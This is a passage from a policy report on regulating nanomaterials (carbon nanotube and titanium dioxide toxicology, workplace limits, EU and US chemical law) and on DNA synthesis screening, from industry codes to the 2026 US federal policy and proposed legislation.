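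The notices that American companies must file before making a new chemical are different, because EPA reviews each one and can attach conditions. It has required gloves and respirators for workers, prohibited releases into rivers and lakes, restricted how a material may be used and sometimes ordered tests. It can also refuse a company's request. Bergeson and Hutton list three requests for low-volume exemptions in the year to mid-2024, two for graphene materials and one for a quantum dot. EPA turned down two of the three and was still considering the other.

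## Toxicology, workplace limits and chemical law

Compulsory reporting can collect only the toxicity data that companies already have. For carbon nanotubes, publicly funded laboratories produced new data, and regulators could use their existing powers over chemicals and workplaces to act on the results. This hazard can therefore be traced most of the way from an experiment on mice to the air in a factory.

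### Long and short fibres in mice

Decades of research on asbestos had shown that a fibre's danger depends more on its shape and durability than on its chemistry. Thin fibres can travel deep into the lung. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow particles and carry them away, but they can't close around a fibre longer than about 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The fibre stays in place and the surrounding tissue becomes inflamed. Over decades this can lead to cancer, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is rare in people never exposed to asbestos.

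In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues tested whether nanotubes behave the same way. According to Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, the team injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of ordinary laboratory mice and looked for inflammation after 24 hours and after seven days. Some mice received long or short fibres of the same type of asbestos. Others received one of four samples of multi-walled nanotubes (tubes nested inside one another). Two samples were long, one was short and one was tangled.

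Long asbestos and both samples of long nanotubes inflamed the lining and produced granulomas, small knots of immune cells that form around something the body can't remove. Short asbestos, short nanotubes and tangled nanotubes did not. Since the long and short asbestos had the same chemistry, and all the nanotubes were carbon, length and straightness are the most likely explanation.

The abdomen has the same kind of lining as the chest, and toxicologists had used it as a substitute for 30 years. But injecting nanotubes into the abdomen skips most of what must happen before they could harm a factory worker. They must get into the air as separate fibres, not as clumps too big to inhale, then reach the deep lung, cross into the narrow space around it and stay there. Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, proposed that particles normally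 drain out of that space through tiny pores, and that long fibres get stuck at the pores. The experiment was also short and, as *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, a 2009 commentary, points out, did not test whether the inflammation would persist or turn into mesothelioma.

Two other injection studies did find mesothelioma, but each had a weakness. In one, a Japanese team used mice bred to be prone to cancer and gave them 60 times Poland's dose. In the other, six of seven rats developed the disease after nanotubes were injected into the scrotum, but none of the seven rats given asbestos did, which makes it hard to know what the test was measuring. A third team injected rats with nanotubes less than a micrometre long and found no mesothelioma after two years, as the length theory would predict.

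Carbon nanotubes also vary in durability. In 2011, *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* reported that one long type lost most of its effect after ten weeks in simulated lung fluid because many of its fibres had become shorter. A single rule for all carbon nanotubes would therefore cover materials with very different hazards.

### Inhaled nanotubes and cancer

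The first evidence that inhaled nanotubes could contribute to cancer came in 2014, from an American experiment by Linda Sargent and colleagues. They gave some mice a chemical that starts lung tumours. A week later they put some of the mice in nanotube dust for five hours a day, five days a week, for three weeks. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* multi-walled nanotubes (2025) gives the results 17 months later:

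| Treatment | Mice with lung tumours |
|---|---|
| Clean air | 13 of 56 (23%) |
| Nanotubes only | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Tumour-starting chemical only | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| Chemical, then nanotubes | 38 of 42 (90%) |

The nanotubes alone had little effect on how many mice developed tumours, but they greatly increased the number that did among mice exposed to the chemical. This could matter for workers who smoke.

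The material was MWCNT-7, a long, stiff type that most of the cancer studies used. In October 2014 a panel of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, relied heavily on Sargent's study when it classed MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The full evaluation, IARC (2017), puts all other nanotubes in the group "not classifiable". For most of them there was too little evidence to judge, so the classification doesn't mean they are safe.

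Two years after the panel met, Kasai, Umeda and colleagues (2016) reported in *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* that MWCNT-7 could cause cancer without another chemical. Their rats breathed the dust for two years, close to a natural lifespan. Lung cancers increased in males at 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air and in both sexes at 2 milligrams. None of the rats developed mesothelioma of the chest lining, the disease that had prompted the comparison with asbestos. A later team put MWCNT-7 directly into rats' windpipes every four weeks for two years and found both lung tumours and mesothelioma at the higher of two doses. The 2008 warning that long nanotubes can be dangerous was right, although the best inhalation evidence is for lung cancer rather than mesothelioma.

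### An advisory limit and binding orders

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American research agency that recommends workplace standards, acted before any of the inhalation cancer results appeared. In April 2013 its *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* recommended that employers keep nanotubes and the slightly thicker carbon nanofibres below 1 microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The recommendation was based mainly on animal studies of lung inflammation and scarring.

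NIOSH chose the figure because it was the lowest concentration that its standard method could measure reliably, not because it considered that level safe. The 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms for a similar reason, and OHS Online (2013) reports that NIOSH lowered the number because of the remaining health risk and better measurement. Even at 1 microgram, NIOSH estimated that 0.5% to 16% of workers could develop early-stage lung effects over a working lifetime. Those are cautious upper estimates extrapolated from rats.

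Employers don't have to follow NIOSH's recommendation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets the binding limits, and it has never set one for nanotubes. Its limit for synthetic graphite, which some suppliers quoted on nanotube safety sheets, is 5,000 times NIOSH's figure.

The EPA could issue binding rules, and did so sooner. In late 2008 it announced that it would generally treat carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so they had to be reviewed before sale. Its consent orders with individual manufacturers set conditions such as full-face respirators, and some also required the manufacturer to pay for a 90-day inhalation study in rats.

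A consent order binds only the company that signs it. To stop a competitor from making the same material without precautions, the EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which requires any other company to notify the agency at least 90 days before departing from the order's conditions. The EPA issued the first such rules for nanotubes in September 2010, for one single-walled and one multi-walled product. The rules exempted nanotubes already fixed in a solid plastic, which workers are unlikely to inhale unless they cut or sand the plastic. To impose these restrictions, the EPA had to find only that the available information was insufficient and that the material might present an unreasonable risk, not prove that it caused cancer.

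### Measurements in factories

The best evidence on American workers' exposure comes from Schubauer-Berigan, Dahm and colleagues (2018), in *Association of pulmonary, cardiovascular, and hematologic metrics with carbon nanotube and nanofiber exposure*. Between December 2012 and September 2014 they visited 12 sites and fitted 108 workers with air samplers for at least two full shifts. The median worker's exposure was about 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre, a tenth of the NIOSH limit. Only seven workers exceeded the limit, or about 8% of participants if the 16 who had never worked with nanotubes are excluded.

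These figures, like the limit, cover only particles small enough to reach the deep lung. When the researchers included larger inhalable particles, which mostly settle higher in the airways, more than a quarter of the workers were above 1 microgram. The few health measures that rose with exposure tended to be more closely associated with these larger particles, so the limit may cover the wrong range of particle sizes.

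It's much harder to show that the limit caused the low readings. The visits began before NIOSH issued it, and NIOSH (2013) said at the time that some companies already used or planned controls that would meet it. Earlier measurements can't serve as a baseline either, because they came from different sites and workers. *Carbon nanotube dosimetry* (2013) gives an average of 10.6 micrograms at eight sites, counting the larger particles. The later study's average is 6.2, about 40% lower, but a few extreme readings dominate it, and it is about 25 times the median.

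The participants may also have been unusually careful. The researchers had a list of 59 companies but considered only 19, mostly those that had been willing to discuss their operations or had taken part in earlier measurements. Schulte, Guerin and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Translational Science Approaches to Protect Workers Exposed to Nanomaterials*, looked for other studies of whether the NIOSH limit had worked and found none. They also found no study of how employers had taken it up. They concluded that the low readings show the limit can be met in practice. This does not establish that the limit changed what employers did.

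Air samplers would also measure only part of the effect of the EPA's orders, because they sat outside any mask, and a respirator protects the worker without changing the concentration in the room.

The workers show little sign of harm so far. Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues found no link between nanotube exposure and lung function or blood pressure. Workers with more exposure reported more respiratory allergies and had faster resting heart rates, but the study tested many health measures against many measures of exposure, so a few such links would probably appear by chance. Sputum from 16 of the 90 workers who gave usable samples contained nanotubes, so some had at least reached the nose, mouth or airways.

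The participants had worked with nanotubes for only about four years on average. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause mesothelioma, so their good health is almost no evidence that nanotubes don't cause cancer.

### European law catches up

Europe regulated nanomaterials mainly through chemicals law. REACH, the European Union's chemical registration system, requires companies to supply safety data on substances they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. When it took effect in 2007, it did not mention nanomaterials, so a company could register a coarse powder and its nanoscale form together, with data on the coarse powder alone.

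The Commission maintained for years that the existing law covered nanomaterials in principle. It eventually revised the annexes to REACH, and since January 2020 companies have had to describe each nanoscale form and supply data relevant to it. Almost 16 years earlier, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended treating nanoparticles as new substances.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) now uses the new annexes. Its *Decision on a compliance check of a set of nanoforms* (2023) ordered a company to supply information missing from the multi-walled nanotube registration it had submitted two years earlier. Small producers can still stay outside the system by making less than a tonne, since a tonne is a lot of such a light and expensive material.

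Cosmetics law moved faster. A 2009 regulation, in force from July 2013, requires companies to write "nano" beside nanomaterials in the ingredient list and, in most cases, to notify the Commission six months before sale. The Commission's scientific advisers can then review the ingredient. In 2024 the Commission banned a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of gold, platinum and copper, after the advisers raised concerns about them. Legislators probably saved several years by adding the nanomaterial rules to a wider revision of cosmetics law that was already under way.

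The strongest and most recent European measure on nanotubes is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024), which classes multi-walled tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled, and as damaging to the lungs after repeated exposure. Germany proposed the classification in 2021 and left out thinner tubes, arguing that they tend to tangle and so don't behave like asbestos.

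Industry wanted a much narrower classification. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, argued for classifying only MWCNT-7, and only as a suspected carcinogen. Its case was partly scientific, since most of the cancer evidence does come from that material. The counter-argument is that the mechanism depends on shape, so a rival product with the same shape should get the same label until someone shows that it is different. The Commission judged that the objections did not cast doubt on its experts' analysis.

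The new classification changed what companies must tell their customers. ECHA's *Justification Document for the Selection of a CoRAP Substance* records that companies had declared no hazard for multi-walled nanotubes in one registration, and only irritation in another. Since May 2026, suppliers have had to label the long, thick kind as able to cause cancer by inhalation. Employers also have stricter duties under a separate EU directive. They must replace a presumed carcinogen where technically possible, and otherwise use it in a closed system or reduce exposure as far as they can. It is too early for measurements to show whether workplaces have changed.

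For silver, the same regulation treats particle size itself as a hazard. When a company assesses whether a mixture is toxic to aquatic life, nanoscale silver counts 100 times as heavily as coarser silver powder.

### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a much older and more widely used material than nanotubes, and the evidence that it causes harm is weaker. It is used in sunscreen and as a white pigment in paint, and food companies used it as the whitener E171. E171 was never sold as a nanomaterial, but up to about half of its particles can be smaller than 100 nanometres.

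In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe. It could not rule out damage to DNA, and therefore could not set a safe daily amount, although it had not shown that E171 harms people who eat it. The EU banned the additive in early 2022, two years after France suspended it, with a transition period until August.

This is a legally binding use of the precautionary approach, and it changed what manufacturers put in sweets and chewing gum. Whether it reduced any harm is disputed. A joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reviewed the additive in 2023 and saw no need for a numerical limit on how much people eat.

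The cancer classification of titanium dioxide was a separate dispute about inhaling the powder. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), the French agency Anses proposed the classification in 2016, ECHA's experts supported a milder version in 2017, and the Commission adopted that version in 2019. It covered powders with particles up to 10 micrometres across, 100 times the usual upper limit for a nanomaterial. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022.

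The case depended on an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling a lot of very fine titanium dioxide. If a rat inhales enough insoluble dust of any kind, its macrophages fill up and stop clearing the lungs, and tumours may develop. ECHA's experts therefore had to estimate how full the macrophages had been, which depends on the volume of the dust. They calculated the volume from the density of single particles. But the particles clump together, and the gaps in the clumps make the same mass take up more room, so the rats' lungs may have been more overloaded than the experts had allowed for.

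On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, against the advice of its Advocate General. It held that the lower court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was right, but that the experts had failed to consider all the relevant factors. The ruling left Europe with no cancer classification for the dust after nine years. It concerns how the experts assessed the study and doesn't establish that the dust is harmless.

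NIOSH used much of the same animal evidence differently. In 2011 it recommended a limit of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for the nanoscale kind, aiming to keep the extra lifetime risk of lung cancer below one in 1,000. Recommendations are easier to defend because they aren't legally binding, which gives manufacturers little reason to sue.

### Magic Nano and other incidents

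The most famous nanotechnology accident involved "Magic Nano", a spray for sealing glass and bathroom tiles that went on sale in Germany in late March 2006. Within days, about 100 people had reported breathing problems, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The maker withdrew the spray, and newspapers around the world reported the first health scare from nanotechnology. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment later established that the spray contained no nanoparticles. "Nano" referred to the thin film it left on surfaces, and the likely cause of the breathing problems was a mist of droplets fine enough to reach the deep lung.

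The regulators did well here, since poison centres spotted the pattern and the product was withdrawn from sale within days. But the hazard was an ordinary consumer one, and no nanotechnology rule would have prevented it.

Two workplace cases are more serious. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who had fallen ill after spraying a coating in a poorly ventilated room. Two died, and the doctors found nanoparticles in the patients' lungs. Critics replied that solvents and fumes could have caused the same damage. In the other case, published in 2010, a man died 13 days after spraying molten nickel without adequate protection, and a post-mortem found nickel nanoparticles in his lungs. The spraying process had created them by accident, so they were not an engineered nanomaterial. Ventilation and a good respirator, which employers already knew about, would probably have prevented both cases.

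### How long it took

Measured from Poland's experiment, the main steps on nanotubes took between two and 18 years:

| Step | Date | Years after the 2008 experiment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First EPA use rules | 2010 | 2 | Yes, for two products |
| NIOSH exposure limit | 2013 | 5 | No |
| IARC classification | 2014 | 6 | No |
| German proposal to the EU | 2021 | 13 | No |
| EU classification applies | 2026 | 18 | Yes |

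Legal procedure took only the last five of the 18 years in Europe. Scientists did not show until 2016 that inhaled nanotubes alone could cause cancer in rats, and no government made a proposal for another five years. Animal experiments of this kind take two years and are expensive, but nothing in the science explains the five-year wait for a proposal.

The EPA acted quickly because it controlled market entry. A company that wanted to sell a new nanotube needed the agency's agreement, so a lack of data counted against the company. Under the European classification system, a substance had no official cancer label until someone had assembled the case for one, so companies benefited when data was missing. The American approach can burden harmless materials, and it misses companies that don't notify the agency. But it produced respirator requirements when the best evidence was still a week-long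 experiment on injected mice.

The strongest argument for some of Europe's delay is probably that faster regulation based on weaker evidence might not have lasted. The titanium dioxide classification rested on a contested experiment, and the courts struck it down. The nanotube classification had several kinds of consistent animal evidence and a mechanism familiar from asbestos, and its definition was narrow enough to exclude tangled nanotubes.

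These rules changed company practice more clearly than the codes of conduct and the registers did. Companies had to put workers in respirators, pay for tests, change labels and take an additive out of food. There is much less evidence that the rules reduced workers' exposure. The nanotube industry was also small enough that few people were at risk during the wait. If nanotubes behave like asbestos, someone who started working with them in 2005 would be most likely to develop mesothelioma in the late 2030s or later.

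## DNA synthesis screening: from company code to funding condition

The EPA could set conditions on nanotubes early because companies needed its agreement before selling a new one. No American agency has had that kind of control over made-to-order DNA in general. For most of the past 20 years, suppliers decided what to check, and officials only gave advice. In 2024 the White House began trying to make screening a condition of research funding.

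### What suppliers check

When a customer orders DNA, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer is genuine and isn't on a government list of prohibited buyers. If either check raises a concern, an expert reviews the order, may ask what the DNA is for, and accepts or refuses it. The supplier keeps a record so that investigators can trace the order later.

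Computers make the first two checks cheap. The expert costs much more and spends a lot of time on false alarms, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives.

Biologists disagree about what should count as a "sequence of concern". The simplest definition is any sequence found only in the pathogens and toxins that the law already controls, but that includes many harmless genes. A definition based on what a sequence does makes more biological sense but is harder to apply, and in 2010 a National Academies committee found that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. American policy has used both definitions. Epstein and colleagues recount that it began with the legal lists in 2010, added other harmful sequences in 2023, and in September 2024 dropped genes with no known role in disease or poisoning.

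### The companies' codes

Some suppliers screened orders before anyone had written a code. Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, was among the first, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it agreed to test new screening software. In December 2004 Congress gave suppliers a legal worry as well by making it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that filling a legitimate order might make them accomplices to a serious crime.

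In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA by mail order, chosen with scientists' help to pose as little danger as possible. The newspaper reported that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer Blue Heron and six other suppliers formed an industry group to agree on common practices. They wanted to prevent misuse and to have sensible rules in place before an attack or accident led to bad ones. The group worked out with the FBI how companies should report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

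A second group, which five German companies had formed in 2007, spent 2008 and 2009 drafting a code of conduct. Under the draft, software would compare each order with the public database of known DNA sequences, and a human expert would then judge the closest match. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, instead proposed an automatic check against a prepared list, with no human review. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many companies already did better, and by September the two manufacturers had withdrawn their plan.

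The German group finished its code on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other suppliers announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own screening protocol. The two codes were very similar, and both required a human expert to review worrying matches. Only the IGSC's protocol lasted, and the consortium has revised it several times, most recently in 2024.

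Signing either code is weak evidence that self-regulation changed what companies did, because the German one mostly described what many suppliers were already doing. The withdrawn plan is better evidence. Two of the largest manufacturers had publicly chosen a cheap method, but within a few months they dropped it and committed to a more expensive one, although no law required it. Pressure from other companies was probably not the only reason. American officials had been working on guidance since 2007 and published their draft eight days after the IGSC's announcement, so the manufacturers may have been trying to stay ahead of the government.

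### Why companies screened without a rule

Having few large suppliers helped. The IGSC has long claimed that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure measures capacity, not the number of suppliers or orders. If it is even roughly right, a handful of companies could cover most of the trade by agreeing among themselves, and each could see what the others were doing.

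The companies also shared a reputation. A company that screened perfectly would still lose business if a competitor's DNA was used in an attack, because customers, politicians and insurers would turn against the whole industry. Epstein and colleagues write that all the companies are aware of this danger. Each therefore has a reason to want the others to screen, an incentive that most of the nanotechnology codes lacked.

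Suppliers screened voluntarily, but partly to avoid breaking the law by accident. The United States controls who may possess or export certain pathogens, toxins and parts of their genomes. A supplier that sent controlled material to an unauthorised customer could be liable even though no law required it to screen. The IGSC explains this to its members in its protocol.

Finally, the cost was small compared with the price of the product, at least in the beginning.

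### Why coverage stalled

According to Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. This is consistent with the 80% figure, because a few companies can hold most of the capacity while hundreds of small ones share the rest. Some small suppliers may also screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap, particularly in poorer countries, to governments that have not yet considered the subject rather than to opposition.

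Falling prices made the problem worse. A gene of 1,000 letters cost roughly $1,000 in the mid-2000s and costs less than $100 today. A $60 expert review of a flagged order would have been 6% of the gene's price then and would be more than 60% now. Suppliers told the US government in 2020 that falling prices had made screening a much larger share of their costs. Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and IBBIS, have since released free screening software, but companies still have to pay someone to review the matches.

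A customer who orders a harmless gene gets nothing extra from a supplier that screens, and may have to wait longer. A company that skips the checks can charge less. NTI notes that the preamble to the November 2026 policy describes this problem, saying that responsible firms have had to compete against those that skip safeguards.

This probably explains why the larger companies began asking for regulation, a request Hopkins describes as rare. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed bills to make screening compulsory. They would gain from such a law because they already pay for screening and their cheaper rivals do not, but they could still be right about the problem.

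Methods varied even among companies that screened orders. Researchers who interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study found that they differed in how sensitive their software was and how they checked their own performance, and blamed the lack of standard oversight. In an independent test that year, 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill orders that the testers thought they should have stopped, although the IGSC called the test misleading.

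### American guidance in 2010 and 2023

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested tying research funding to the use of suppliers that met them. The officials who took up its report preferred voluntary guidance because they thought it would be easy to update as the science changed and would not need a new regulator.

The health department issued the guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies it as the world's first national screening guidance. It asked suppliers to check customers and sequences, follow up on concerns, contact the FBI if they could not resolve them, and keep records for eight years. Officials turned down several requests from the public consultation, including a list of approved customers and a right to appeal refused orders. Many companies were relieved to have a standard, although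 some thought it was lower than the one they already followed.

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that suppliers widely followed the guidance. It also noted that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers for gene-length DNA, so a rule limiting where they could buy it would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply. The advisory board had suggested such a rule nine years earlier.

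Ease of updating turned out to be a weak argument for voluntary guidance. Officials opened a review in 2018, the year the Canadian team published its horsepox work. The review lapsed and restarted in 2020, and the new version appeared in October 2023, 13 years after the first. Meanwhile, the IGSC had revised its own protocol twice and gone beyond the government's list of pathogens.

The second version was still voluntary, but it covered RNA as well as DNA and added advice for customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. Federal Register (2023) gives the spread of these machines as one reason for revising the old text. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, customers should keep records when they pass on sequences of concern, and manufacturers should check both who is buying a machine and each sequence before the machine makes it.

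### The funding condition of 2024

California was the first to attach a screening requirement to public money. A state law of August 2022 required the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favoured suppliers with safeguards, and requested that the University of California do the same. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* describes an online dashboard that the two systems built for their buyers. It lists suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria, so the industry's private code became part of a public purchasing rule. Maryland had considered a stricter bill in 2021, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for uncertified suppliers. Its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

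The federal version came from an executive order on artificial intelligence that President Biden signed in October 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced it in the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) and expected that other research funders might adopt the same requirement.

Suppliers would attest to their own compliance, as Eurofins Genomics did in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a letter to customers from its quality assurance department. They could also choose their own screening software, according to a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security website that listed for buyers the companies that had attested. Biden had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, to write specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop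 stress tests. Neither had finished when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned dates for the 2024 screening framework as 26 April 2025 for the first stage and October 2026 for a stricter one. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which dealt mainly with risky pathogen research but also told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and Epstein and colleagues found researchers unsure which rules applied in the meantime. Some thought the 2023 guidance was still in effect, while others thought the 2024 framework had replaced it and then disappeared, leaving nothing in effect.

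If suppliers screened less during this gap, when the funding condition no longer applied, that would suggest the condition had some effect, whereas unchanged screening would be due to the companies' own code or fear of liability. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of screening before and during the gap.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Like the framework, it applies to people and institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance, says in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that the health and agriculture departments will maintain the public list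 of these suppliers.

The main change is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Its own statement | Use of a screener that NIST has verified, and a place on the public list |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice | Must meet NIST's standards |
| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and the supplier reports concerns it can't resolve |
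| Benchtop machines | The maker checks the buyer, with sequence checks planned for October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

A "screener" here is whoever runs the sequence check, which may be an outside service. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. In 2007, Drew Endy, now at Stanford University, and three co-authors presented mandatory use of approved screening software as one option for governing DNA synthesis, and it became federal policy 19 years later.

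NIST already has a set of test sequences. EBRC (2025), a statement from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, says that the set works well and that industry generally accepts the pass marks. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and the consortium had already asked for more funding for the agency.

The penalties apply to whoever receives the grant and include loss of funding and a ban of up to five years. NTI explains that compliance also counts in payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties will give universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy, which the guidance never did.

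*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Endy thought that the move from voluntary screening to verification was real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and also to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

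The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply from about 11 October 2027. Until then, the policy will have no record of compliance.

### Private buyers and Congress

The rule is aimed at honest researchers, whom no one is worried about. It affects other buyers only through the suppliers. A company that wants federally funded customers has to set up proper screening, and it may then find it simplest to screen everyone. Esvelt hopes this will happen, but the policy doesn't require it, and as NTI observes, a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

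*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. The policy probably covers less of the DNA market than that figure suggests, because the market extends well beyond pathogen research and pharmaceutical companies are among its main customers. Executive Order 14292 had asked for a plan to reach privately funded buyers, but the policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders".

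Members of Congress from both parties have proposed closing the gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and check customers, and the Commerce Department would decide which sequences to screen for. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records a bipartisan House bill on the same subject, which was introduced on 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

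NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one that has Commerce write binding rules within a year and NIST test the screeners. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress. That timing is realistic, because bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Earlier bills on gene synthesis, from 2023, did not pass. Hopkins lists 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, up from three between 2006 and 2018, and sees growing momentum. But the 18 include letters, strategy papers and bills that never passed, and the only statute on the whole list is California's.

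On 3 June 2026 a group of biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. Two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) prints the text and reports that the chief executives of the major AI companies agree.

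The signatories argue that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and that lack of knowledge, which has kept most people from making biological weapons, may therefore become less of a barrier. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and add that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. They value records because investigators could use them to trace an order that raised no alarm at the time, and because the prospect of being traced may deter people.

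The AI executives support a law that would place little burden on them, since DNA suppliers would do the screening. They may also prefer that another industry be responsible for the main safeguard. But the large DNA suppliers want a law too, even though they would have to comply with it.

### Rules in other countries

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that closely resembles the American guidance of 2023. It adds some detail, such as asking suppliers to have customers update their information every 18 months.

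The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 is much stricter. It would require all suppliers in the EU to screen, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Hopkins expects adoption in 2027. New Zealand's government has proposed compulsory screening as part of a wider gene technology bill, which has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

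China has no national screening policy, although two of its large suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the IGSC. A 2024 international standard also covers screening, and companies in any country can cite it. In countries without a national policy, the consortium's code and the standard provide most of the screening rules that a government might otherwise set.

Hopkins argues that American rules could make up for missing ones abroad. American buyers make an estimated 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet their requirements. Hopkins therefore thinks American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That estimate may be right for a law covering the whole American market, but it is too high for a funding condition, because the purchasing figure includes drug companies and other private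 buyers, and a supplier could use one process for federal grantees and another for everyone else.

### The main objections

Some researchers consider compulsory screening mostly for show. They argue that oversight tied to public grants already keeps laboratories safe, and that practical skill is a bigger obstacle to making a pathogen than access to DNA. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support the point about skill. But the Canadian horsepox team used mail-order DNA, so the supplier is a real barrier for a trained group, and the funding rules that critics rely on do not apply to someone without a grant. Gronvall, who has supported screening since 2010, calls it one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

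The burden on small laboratories is a more practical worry. A laboratory that buys ordinary genes from a large supplier should notice little, because it only has to choose a company from the public list. Laboratories that study pathogens will have more forms to fill in, and those planning to buy a synthesizer may pay more for it. The extra work for biosafety officers will be hardest on small universities, which may have only one officer. Since a single violation can count against the whole institution, some of these universities will probably impose stricter rules than the policy requires.

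Small suppliers have a better case. A large company can spread the cost of experts and record-keeping over many orders, so regulation may protect it from competitors. Hopkins suggests that outside screening services and public NIST standards would help newcomers, who could buy screening instead of building their own. The free software also helps, if NIST verifies it.

Technology may also make screening less effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote that Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. The three, who have spent years promoting screening, welcomed the new policy but wrote that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put their efforts elsewhere.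 As far as they could tell, nobody worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

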